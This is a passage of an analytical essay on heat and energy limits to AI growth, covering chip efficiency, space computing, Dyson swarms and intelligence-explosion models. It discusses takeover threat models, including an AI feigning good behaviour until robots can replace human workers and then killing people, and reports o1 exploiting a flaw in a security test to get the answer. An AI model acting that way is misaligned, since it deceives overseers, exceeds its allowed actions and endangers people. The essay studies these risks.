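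Present chip technology could close only part of the gap. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy that ordinary transistors and wires could use. A transistor that stored only *k*T ln 2 of energy would often flip at random, so reliable ones need 10 to 100 times as much. Wires are a bigger problem, because sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, an estimate meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. That is about 235 times NVIDIA's figure for 4-bit work, or about eight doublings.

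Even a millionfold gain in efficiency allows only about 20 more doublings of computing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A system would use up the gain in 20 years if its computing needs doubled every year, or in 20 months if they doubled every month. Power use could double 18 times before the heat became dangerous. The efficiency gain raises the total to 38 doublings of computing, which roughly doubles the time until that point.

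So far, better chips haven't reduced AI's power use. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year. At that rate, a millionfold gain would take 41 years. As of 2025, the power needed to train leading models was still doubling every year because developers added computing faster than the chips improved.

Chilling the chips wouldn't get around the limit on Earth. A colder chip can erase a bit with less heat, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to bring the total back to *k*T ln 2 at the outside temperature.

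### Computers that run backward

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4. The 4 could also have come from 1 and 3, so the computer has lost information. A reversible computer avoids the loss by running the calculation backward once it has saved the answer, as Bradbury described. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed this in 1973. His first version took twice as long as an ordinary calculation, and in 1989 he showed how to save much of that time by using slightly more memory.

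Reversible computers still give off some heat because changing the voltage in a wire warms the wire, and faster changes warm it more. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2022 Hannah Earley worked out the exact relation between heat and speed. She has since co-founded Vaire Computing, which is trying to build a commercial reversible chip.

The relation favors large numbers of slow chips. In the simplest case, the heat from each operation is proportional to the chip's speed *f*. Then *N* chips do *C* = *Nf* operations a second, and their power use is proportional to

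*Nf*² = *C*²/*N*

Ten times as many chips, each at a tenth of the speed, would do the same work with a tenth of the heat. But doubling the computing without using more power takes four times as many chips. Ten such doublings would take a million times as many, and the factories that made them would produce heat too.

Reversible chips would also be slower. AI calculations often split well across many processors, but any step that must wait for the one before it would take longer. A superintelligence using these chips could keep increasing its total computing power, though each chain of thought would be slower. It would also have to erase some information to correct errors, so it could not avoid the Landauer limit completely.

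### Using AI to save heat elsewhere

In their March 2026 paper, Zhu and Zhu ask whether the growth of computing should stop and answer with "an unequivocal no". They argue that living and technological systems naturally evolve to use more energy, and systems that stop adapting eventually die out. They also expect advanced AI to cut the heat the rest of civilization produces. If each joule of computing removed ten joules of waste elsewhere, they write, more computing would reduce the planet's total heat.

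Zhu and Zhu use shipping as an example. More than 40,000 large ships are at sea at any time, and planning the best route for all of them would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing. They estimate that poor routes waste tens of thousands of tons of fuel. On those figures, each joule of computing would save roughly 10,000 joules of fuel. But all the world's ships use only about 0.4 TW, so a 10 percent saving would be about 0.04 TW, a little less than data centers already use.

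The total possible saving is small for the same reason. Human energy use is 20 TW, so AI can't save more than that. If AI saved ten joules for each joule it used, it would save the full 20 TW by using 2 TW, which data centers would reach in a little over five doublings. A runaway may begin at 12,000 TW, and saving all 20 TW would postpone it by less than a hundredth of a doubling.

The argument from evolution doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake either. Even if past systems tended to use more energy, a system able to foresee the damage might not. Zhu and Zhu want to hold the combined heat of people and AI at or below today's level. Under that cap, even if AI took over the whole human energy supply, data centers could grow only 400-fold, or fewer than nine doublings. After that, AI could grow only by becoming more efficient or leaving the planet, so their proposal includes much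 of the slowdown they reject.

They also answer people who think a superintelligence would simply calculate a safe margin and stay within it. They reply that nobody can observe a climate perfectly, and that a civilization running right at the limit could not absorb a shock its models had missed, such as a climate feedback. This is a good objection to running right at the limit, but a system could meet most of it by stopping one doubling short, which would keep half of the permitted heat in reserve.

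### Sunlight on the ground

Fission and fusion plants add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. A plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules of heat to the environment for each joule of electricity it produces. A solar panel uses light that would mostly have become heat anyway.

Zhu and Zhu therefore call solar power thermodynamically safe, which is nearly right, but dark panels can add heat when they cover brighter ground. For example, a desert might reflect 35 percent of sunlight, while panels reflect 10 percent and turn 20 percent into electricity. In average sunlight of 250 W/m², the panels yield 50 W/m² of electricity and absorb about 62 W/m² more than the sand did. That is 1.2 joules of new heat for each joule of electricity, well under half the nuclear figure. Panels floating on the sea would add hardly any heat, because the sea already absorbs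 most of the sunlight.

Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, or 60,000 TW. This is generous, because panels would have to convert nearly two thirds of the roughly 94,000 TW of sunlight that reaches Earth's land and sea. Panels with 25 percent efficiency on all of the land would yield about 7,000 TW and leave no room for farms or forests. Even 60,000 TW is only two to four doublings more than fuel allows, depending on whether one counts the fuel's heat or the electricity it yields.

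Panels on that scale would no longer be harmless, because they would absorb sunlight that the Earth now reflects. Land, sea and ice reflect about 23 W/m² back to space. Black panels covering the whole surface would absorb nearly all of this, which is close to the 24 W/m² or so of extra heat at which a runaway may begin in the climate model of Leconte and colleagues. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down wouldn't help, because the beam would add heat just as a reactor does.

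### Shading the planet

A superintelligence could also offset the heat from its machines, watt for watt, by blocking sunlight. To offset 24 W/m², it would need to block a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. To do this, a shade in space would have to cover at least 13 million square kilometers, nearly the area of Antarctica.

Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be easier to put in place but probably couldn't offset all the heat. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cut the Earth's heating by about 3 W/m² at its peak and cooled the planet by about half a degree. A superintelligence would need eight times that effect continuously. Particles also clump together when there are many of them, and bigger particles reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner.

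A gentler measure would be to remove the greenhouse gases that people have added, which would offset nearly seventy times today's energy use.

Blocking all sunlight would leave the planet dark, but the machines could then replace the Sun as the Earth's source of heat. They could give off about 263 W/m² before a runaway might begin, which is 11 times the 24 W/m² possible in full sunlight, or 3.5 doublings. The shade would also have to keep working. If a shade offsetting 24 W/m² failed, the surface would warm by about 0.8 K in the first year, leaving time to switch machines off. If a complete shade failed while the machines kept running, the surface would warm by about 8 K in the first year.

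A shade would also compete with solar power on the ground, because it blocks light that the panels could use. The shade could carry its own solar cells, but then the system might as well put the computers beside them.

### Computers in orbit

Like the Earth itself, a computer in orbit can cool itself only by radiating. A radiator at 300 K with 90 percent of the output of a perfect one gives off

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 413 W/m²

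A 1-gigawatt computer would therefore need 2.4 square kilometers of radiating surface, or a flat panel of 1.2 square kilometers that radiates from both sides. At 350 K, the panel could shrink to about 0.65 square kilometers. These figures ignore the sunlight and the Earth's infrared that the radiator would absorb.

Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling a gigawatt-scale computer in orbit would take fins spanning several square kilometers. That size is about right, but the computer's solar panels would be larger than the radiator, covering 2.9 square kilometers at 25 percent efficiency. The radiator would also need to face away from the Earth, which fills nearly a third of the sky in low orbit and would otherwise absorb much of the heat.

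Companies have begun testing data centers in space on a very small scale. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single data-center processor, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Elon Musk has proposed much larger data centers in space, which Zhu and Zhu welcome as a way to keep heat away from the biosphere. A processor like Starcloud's draws about 700 watts, so reaching 1 gigawatt would take about 20 doublings. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data center on the ground has been doubling every ten months.

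Launching the machines also heats the Earth. Zhu and Zhu point out that an orbital data center must save at least as much heat as its launch released. Suppose a 1-gigawatt computer with its panels and radiators weighs 10,000 tonnes, and a large rocket burns about 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit. Running the same computer on the ground with nuclear power would release three gigawatts of heat, so the orbital version would make up for its launch in about three weeks.

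Launching new computers into space limits heat more effectively when growth is slow. If the system doubled every year, the launches would release about a twenty-seventh of the heat that new computers and reactors on the ground would have produced, so the system could double nearly five more times before producing as much heat. If it doubled every month, the launches would release almost half as much heat as the ground equipment, which would allow only about one more doubling. Better launchers could release much less heat, since an object in low orbit has only about 35 megajoules of energy per kilogram. Still, a fast-growing system would do better to build its computers from material already in space.

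### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for doing this on a large scale comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. To show how easily a civilization could spread between galaxies, they calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would launch probes to every galaxy within reach. To collect that energy, the civilization would first build a Dyson swarm of solar collectors out of the planet Mercury, using power from the first collectors to mine material for more.

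Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors arrives back at Mercury as useful energy.
2. The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material into space.
4. Turning that material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

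One square kilometer of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun delivers about 3 gigawatts. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, a tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of material off Mercury each second, or about a billion kilograms a year. If half of this becomes collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square meter, each square kilometer provides enough material for roughly 130 more every year, or about 670 in five years. Six five-year rounds, each multiplying the collector area by 670, would produce enough to surround the Sun.

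Armstrong and Sandberg find that the whole planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. By their figures, it would take closer to 40 years if every kilogram had to wait the full five years. The difference matters little, because the growth is exponential either way.

Heat would also limit how fast Mercury could be taken apart. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that turning the Sun's full output into heat on Mercury would bring the planet's surface to about 97,000 K. Even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K. The essay therefore expects the work to hit a heat limit after about two decades. If the surface had to stay at 2,000 K, around which much of the planet's rock and iron would melt, taking Mercury apart would need about 850 years, even if half of the energy went into lifting material instead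 of becoming heat.

This is a strong objection to the 31-year figure, but lighter collectors would avoid most of the problem. The essay notes that using a small fraction of Mercury would reduce the energy needed nearly in proportion. Removing a thousandth of the planet would take about a year and a half at 2,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors contain enough metal for a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick, but they expect the builders to use a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, held up by struts. The builders could also mine asteroids, which would shed heat more easily because they are small and far apart.

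A superintelligence trying to avoid heating the Earth would need only a tiny part of the swarm at first. To match the 12,000 TW at which a runaway may begin, it would need about 4 million square kilometers of collectors, which it would have after 12 to 17 years under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. Even if all of that power became heat on Mercury, it would add only about 160 W/m², far less than the planet already gets from the Sun. Completing the swarm would take about 35 more doublings. Thinking across the complete swarm would also be slow, since a signal takes more than six minutes to cross Mercury's orbit.

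Leaving the Earth would therefore replace self-restraint only if the system could build in space fast enough. A system that doubled every year would take 18 years to reach the limit on Earth. If it sent its first equipment to Mercury early enough, its growth could continue in the swarm without a pause. A system that doubled every month would reach the limit in 18 months and might then have to hold back on Earth for a decade or more. It could avoid the wait only if it built collectors much more quickly than Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

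### Waiting for a colder universe

The most patient option is to wait for the universe itself to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose as an answer to the Fermi paradox that advanced civilizations may be aestivating, or lying dormant until then, as some animals do through a hot summer.

Space is now about 3 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years and then stay there. The Landauer limit falls in proportion, so a joule could eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone would then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. They consider 10⁻⁸ K a more practical working temperature, at which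 a joule would still erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can today.

They also find that computing quickly itself wastes energy. A machine's temperature rises with the fourth root of its power, and erasing a bit takes more energy at a higher temperature, so a fixed store of energy allows fewer erasures when the machine uses it quickly. Using the energy 10,000 times more slowly would give ten times as much computing.

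Here the civilization would hold back to get more from its energy, rather than to avoid damaging its hardware. Besides being intelligent, it must act as a singleton, keep others out of its territory for a very long time, and hardly discount the future. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to expand quickly at first to secure its raw materials, and only then go dormant.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting for the universe to cool would gain nothing. The universe is full of matter that hasn't reached equilibrium and can take up a computer's entropy, so the computer doesn't have to dump it into the background radiation, as the aestivation argument assumes. For example, an engine can run on the heat that flows from a hot object to a cold one. Until the two reach the same temperature, the engine can power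 a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder object. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the objects are from equilibrium, so it is the same today as in a trillion years.

By this argument, a civilization gains from waiting only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. Within that model they seem to be right, and their result gives a patient civilization another reason to expand. It could build insulated containers from even cold, inert matter, trap some of today's background radiation in them, let the radiation outside cool, and run an engine on the difference.

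## Whether restraint for its own sake would protect people

A machine that slowed its growth to protect its hardware would stop growing when the heat reached the limit its hardware could tolerate. People would survive only if they could tolerate that much heat too, or if the machine stopped earlier for some other reason.

### What people, crops and hardware can stand

When the air is hotter than a person's skin, only sweating cools the body, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Researchers therefore often measure heat stress by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It equals the air temperature when humidity is 100 percent and is lower in drier air.

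Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, treated a sustained wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as too hot for people to adapt to. They estimated that some regions would start to reach it with about 7 °C of global warming. At 11 or 12 °C of warming, such regions would include the places where most people now live.

Later work suggests a lower limit. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, simulated a young man in summer clothes who is barely active and out of the sun. They called conditions unlivable if his core temperature reached 38 °C within six hours. In very humid air this happened at 34 °C, and at 50 °C it happened at any humidity. The wet-bulb temperature at the limit ranged from 33.3 °C in humid heat to 20.9 °C in dry heat, and physical work lowered the limits further. These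 limits mark where ordinary life becomes unsustainable, well short of certain death. But *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in the European heat wave of 2003 at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C.

Crops and ecosystems would suffer sooner. Maize yields drop steeply the longer the crop spends above about 30 °C, and biodiversity may collapse at about 6 °C of warming. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that a civilization could retreat into climate-controlled habitats, but it would then have to grow its food there too.

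Hardware can tolerate more warming than people can because it runs at higher temperatures. Skin at 35 °C can't lose heat to surroundings with a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, but a chip at 90 °C easily can. If 12 °C of global warming raised the temperature of a machine's cooling water from 20 °C to 32 °C, about a fifth more cooling equipment could compensate. Warming that made most inhabited places unlivable would therefore do the machine little harm beyond requiring this extra equipment.

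### The gap in doublings

Hardware can tolerate much higher temperatures than people can, but only a few doublings of power use separate the two limits, because a runaway greenhouse may begin at about 12,000 TW and ordinary chips would not survive it.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that 12 °C of warming would take 22,000 TW, leaving out feedbacks. With feedbacks, less power would cause the same warming. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that feedbacks multiply the warming by two and a half, as in the usual estimate for carbon dioxide. Feedbacks would probably be stronger on a much hotter planet, so the lower rows may understate how much warming a given amount of power would cause.

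| Effect | Warming | Power use | Doublings left before a runaway may begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner's acceptable limit | 1 °C | 700 TW | 4.1 |
| Biodiversity may collapse | 6 °C | 4,100 TW | 1.5 |
| Some regions too hot for people | 7 °C | 4,800 TW | 1.3 |
| Most inhabited places too hot for people | 12 °C | 8,300 TW | 0.5 |

The margin of safety a machine kept for its own sake could therefore determine whether people survived. If it stopped one doubling short of the runaway, at 6,000 TW, the Earth would eventually warm by about 9 °C. If it stopped two doublings short, the Earth would warm by about 4 °C, which would severely damage farms and ecosystems, but most people might survive.

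The oceans warm slowly, which would also help. If the machine ran at 6,000 TW for ten years and then moved its industry into space, the Earth would warm by only about 3 °C. But greenhouse gases count against the same allowance, and Sherwood and Huber say that burning fossil fuels could eventually cause 12 °C of warming on its own.

All this assumes that a runaway would threaten the machine. A machine with enough industry in space, or with hardware that worked at the temperatures of a runaway, could keep heating the Earth long after everyone was dead.

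Early on, the machine would also need people. The Sociable reports that, according to researchers at the RAND Corporation, an AI would need four things to threaten humanity with extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. While people run the mines, chip factories and power plants, heat that kills them also stops the machine.

A superintelligence's dependence on human workers would probably end too soon to protect people. Approaching the heat limit would take hundreds of times the world's present energy supply. People could hardly build and staff that many power plants, so robots would almost certainly be doing the work by then.

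### Death as a side effect

RAND's list also includes the objective of causing human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. But an AI that heated the Earth by 12 °C would kill a great many people even without aiming to cause extinction.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that an indifferent AI would normally kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. In the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he compares people to ants that die when someone builds a skyscraper. The ants' survival doesn't affect the builders' plans, even though the builders don't hate them.

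One reason Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?* is that living things contain energy. The Sun offers far more, but the AI could use both, and it would use the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Soares estimates from memory that a square meter of biosphere holds about ten times the energy the same area gets from the Sun in a day, which is roughly right. Still, all the living matter on Earth would run 12,000 TW of machinery for less than three weeks. That extra energy would be useful to an AI in a hurry but hardly worth collecting if it was willing to wait.

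Soares's other main reason doesn't depend on energy, so it could apply even to a machine that ran cool. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this.

The way a machine limited its heat could also kill people. Its solar panels could cover the farmland, and a Dyson swarm could block the sunlight that plants need.

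If an AI enclosed the Sun in a swarm of machines, the Earth might not freeze, although Soares expects it would. The swarm would have to radiate away the energy it used, so if it sat inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before. But that energy would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use for photosynthesis, so nearly everything that eats would starve.

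### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that a superintelligence with solar collectors around the Sun would leave a gap for Earth only if it wanted to, even though the gap would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares this to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, though $77 is the same share of his $170 billion.

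Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Under the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't mean that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land or sunlight it lives on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many owners the work was no longer worth the cost of the hay. To pay for its sunlight, humanity would have to use that light to produce something the superintelligence valued more than anything the superintelligence could make with it.

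The argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight, instead of using a few gigawatts and stopping. Yudkowsky expects this partly because companies train AI to persist with hard problems. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a security test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. He also argues that an AI satisfied with modest results might still build a more ambitious one to work for it, and that companies would replace an AI that did too little.

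The o1 example shows persistence at a single task, not a desire for all of the Sun's energy. The argument about companies is stronger, because even if most systems were easily satisfied, a single ambitious one could use up the sunlight unless the others stopped it.

### How much a little care could do

Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both think that an AI could easily spare the resources to keep people alive, but that it wouldn't do so without a motive. They disagree about whether it would have one.

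In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had seized power would have an 85 percent chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might have acquired the motive in training, or others who cared about people, perhaps aliens, might offer it something in return for sparing them. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at about 20 percent, for example because the AI was impatient or in a race. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would keep people alive.

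He puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, after allowing for AIs that care more or don't want to expand quickly. Counting every cause of death, he expects half of all people to die after a takeover, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. A critic who replied to Soares's post also thought the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50 percent than to 99.

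One of Greenblatt's readers accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With Greenblatt's failure rate, the chance that a small motive would protect people is then only about one in ten. None of these numbers is based on data, so the gap between 70 percent and 10 percent mostly reflects different guesses about what motives training gives an AI.

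The same reader gives an example of how weak the motive could be and still protect people. If an AI counted each person it killed as a loss of 1 point and each star it could use as a gain of 1,000, killing 8 billion people would be as bad by its count as losing 8 million stars. It would therefore spare everyone rather than kill them for a few years' use of one solar system.

Soares thinks an AI that cared slightly about people could still be bad for them. Humans liked some things about wolves and bred them into dogs. An AI that liked some things about people might likewise turn them into something that suited it better. Greenblatt counts a change that drastic as death if the person didn't agree to it.

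Even an AI that kept people alive and unchanged might not limit its heat. Greenblatt says it could shelter them and still boil the oceans. Yudkowsky calculates that powering all human bodies would take 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each. Cooling the shelters and growing food would take much more, but an AI with thousands of terawatts could supply it. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to care about something besides people's survival.

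### Whether regulation could stop it first

The forum commenter who in 2023 expected ordinary environmental regulation to stop the buildout was counting on the smaller problems it would cause along the way. Regulators would have to act over land, water, electricity prices or the sheer size of the machines, because the effect on the climate would give them little reason to. When AI used as much energy as all of humanity does now, its direct heat would warm the Earth by about 0.03 °C. Starting from today's data centers, AI would reach that level in nearly nine years if its power use doubled every year, but in less than nine months if it doubled every month, and many power plants take longer than nine months to get a permit.

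Another participant replied that a superintelligence would kill everyone before they knew it existed, perhaps with an engineered virus. If so, controlling its heat later wouldn't protect people, because they would be dead before it had measurably warmed the planet.

The first commenter doubted that a machine could design such a virus without testing it, or be sure enough of success on the first attempt. The commenter thought it would be safer for the machine to cooperate with people and then expand beyond the Earth. An AI that still relied on people to maintain its hardware would also be killing itself if it killed them. It would first need robots that could run mines, factories and power plants, and people could see those robots.

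But they might not object. A company would probably build the robots for profit, and the AI could behave well until they were ready. So regulation could work while the AI still needs people, if governments are willing to limit machines that haven't yet harmed anyone. Once the AI could do without people, regulation would protect them only if the AI chose to obey it.

### The restraint that would protect people

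To protect people, the system would have to base its limit on how much heat they can tolerate. Keeping direct warming to 1 °C would limit the machines on Earth to about 700 TW, a little over four doublings below the runaway threshold. A patient system would need to care only slightly about people to accept this limit, even if it delayed the system's whole expansion by four years.

For its restraint to protect people, a superintelligence would have to value living people as they are, along with the food, land and light they depend on. A system that cared only about the planet's temperature could keep the Earth cool in ways that starved everyone. The superintelligence would also need to have these values before it could manage without people, and keep them when it redesigned itself. A system that reliably obeyed people could do without these values, but then the people in charge of it would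 choose its limit on heat.

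## What heat means for an intelligence explosion

An AI could become far more capable without noticeably warming the Earth, because better software can run on computers that already exist. Heat becomes a serious limit only when growth depends on building more machines. By then, the system deciding what to do about the heat may already be a superintelligence.

### Software, chips and factories

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which produce AI systems that find still better ones. The research group Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year. Ten doublings would let the same computers do about a thousand times as much work without giving off more heat. The heat from all of today's data centers warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, so planetary heat can't slow this loop.

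In the chip loop, AI systems design better chips and help factories make more of them. A better chip can replace an old one without using more power, but every additional chip adds to power use. Suppose total computing doubles every year and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, as they have recently. Power use then grows by 43 percent a year and reaches 12,000 TW, the level at which a runaway greenhouse may begin, in 35 years. Without the efficiency gains, it would take 18 years. If efficiency doubled eight more times and then stopped improving, it would take 26 years. Eight doublings is about the most that present technology allows. Heat could therefore slow this loop, but at that pace it probably wouldn't do so for decades.

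In the industrial loop, robots and factories build more robots and factories, along with the mines and power plants that supply them. Unless the machines become more efficient, each doubling of their number doubles their power use. This loop therefore leads most directly to the heat limit.

Forethought expects the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly than the other two. Thinking is easier to automate than physical work, robots improve more slowly than AI software, and building a factory takes longer than training a model. If that is right, much of the rise in intelligence will have happened before the factories produce dangerous amounts of heat. The heat would limit what a superintelligence could build on Earth, but it would come too late to prevent one from arising.

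### How fast factories could multiply

Forethought describes an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold through better work, better management and more people in manual jobs. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 200 TW and eventually warm the Earth by about 0.3 °C. In the second stage, robots would take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines would take over the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

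Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the robots would at first double in number about once a year. The first starts from American manufacturers, which produce about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment they use. If all of that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The second method calculates how long a humanoid robot would need to work to pay for its own construction. The simplest calculation gives five months, and corrections, some upward and some downward, raise this to about a year. Both methods are rough, but their results are reasonably close.

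The pace would probably increase as the robots became cheaper to make. Based on past cost reductions in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It uses animals as a guide to the upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

The table combines these rates with the growth in power use needed to reach 12,000 TW. It assumes that power use doubles along with the number of machines, that the energy comes from fuel, and that the doubling time never falls below the rats' six weeks. The results also depend on whether the robots begin as a small industry or take over all of the world's existing industry.

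| Pace, starting at one doubling a year | Starting from today's data centers (0.05 TW) | Starting from all human energy use (20 TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 18 years | 9 years |
| Growth rate doubles every five doublings | 7 years | 5 years |
| Growth rate doubles every three doublings | 5 years | 4 years |
| Growth rate doubles every doubling | 3 years | 2 years |

These times are counted from when robots can run the whole industrial loop, and nobody knows when that will be. If it happened in 2035, to pick a date only for illustration, a runaway would start between 2037 and 2053, based on the table. At six weeks per doubling, the machines would go from 700 TW, which eventually warms the Earth by 1 °C, to 12,000 TW in about six months, so a limit meant to protect people would have to be in place before the first serious warming.

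The fast rows are much less certain than the slow one. They extend cost trends far beyond the observed range and assume that every part of industry speeds up together. Forethought acknowledges that if one kind of equipment improved slowly, it could hold back the rest. That might happen with power plants, in which case the planet would warm more slowly.

Forethought also considers whether robots would reach the limit of what the Earth can support before their numbers began doubling quickly. It assumes that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet, or about 10,000 TW, which would run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each. That is about 30 doublings above the number of humanoid robots built so far, and Forethought expects doubling times to fall to days or weeks well before then. If the robots ran on fuel instead, the Earth would be very close to the start of a runaway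 by the time they reached that number.

### Returns on reinvestment

Whether the loops lead to an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its intelligence to get more computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to do the same again.

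He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

If *k* is below 1, an AI's self-improvement would die out. Yudkowsky considers the case in which the gain is only the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that put 1,000 units of work into itself would gain about 7 units (using natural logarithms). If it then put in 1,007 units, it would again gain about 7, so reinvesting the gain would achieve almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy, and if it is far above 1, a single system could pull well ahead of everyone else.

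The reactor also shows that *k* alone doesn't determine how fast something grows. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 percent of them came out late. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories is like the slow reactor. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI can first improve its software and rent or steal existing computers, and only later builds new hardware. Most of the early growth therefore adds little heat.

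Yudkowsky deliberately leaves out AIs that would prefer to grow more slowly than they could. He reasons that designing such an AI makes sense only if its fastest possible growth would be dangerous, so researchers should work that out first. He mentions Freitas's heat limits only in a footnote, where he attributes them to the assumption that someone is watching for unexplained heat. His analysis therefore doesn't address whether a superintelligence would restrain itself.

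In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the returns could stay high for long. He points out that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose about eighteenfold. A single slow step can also hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. More hardware also seems to bring much smaller gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

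If each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of ability, the 18 doublings before a runaway would bring only 18 equal steps. The heat limit would then hold a superintelligence back less than it seems, since each further doubling would add just one more step. But the size of a step depends on how we measure ability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

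### Where a ceiling enters

Ord asks when growth would be faster than exponential. Many models start from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's capability and *c* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity after a finite time, which means that the model must stop fitting reality before then.

Some recent models use the efficiency of AI software as *A*. The amount of research the AI can do is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available for it, and the equation becomes

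d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is 1 or less because researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, software improves faster than exponentially even if the AI gets no more chips.

In this model, a limit on heat affects only *C*, so it can delay a software explosion but can't prevent one. With illustrative values of 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for β, a system with a thousandth of the computing power it would otherwise have had would improve its software about 126 times more slowly at any given *A*. But the exponent would still be 1.2, so growth would still be faster than exponential.

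Ord argues that such models make infinite growth look too easy, because improvement comes in separate rounds. If the time each round takes, which he calls the "generation time", has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be much faster than exponential. If each round adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42 and then 1,806, but it never reaches infinity. It could do so only if the length of the rounds shrank quickly towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined computers that took two years to double in speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, which would bring infinite speed after four years.

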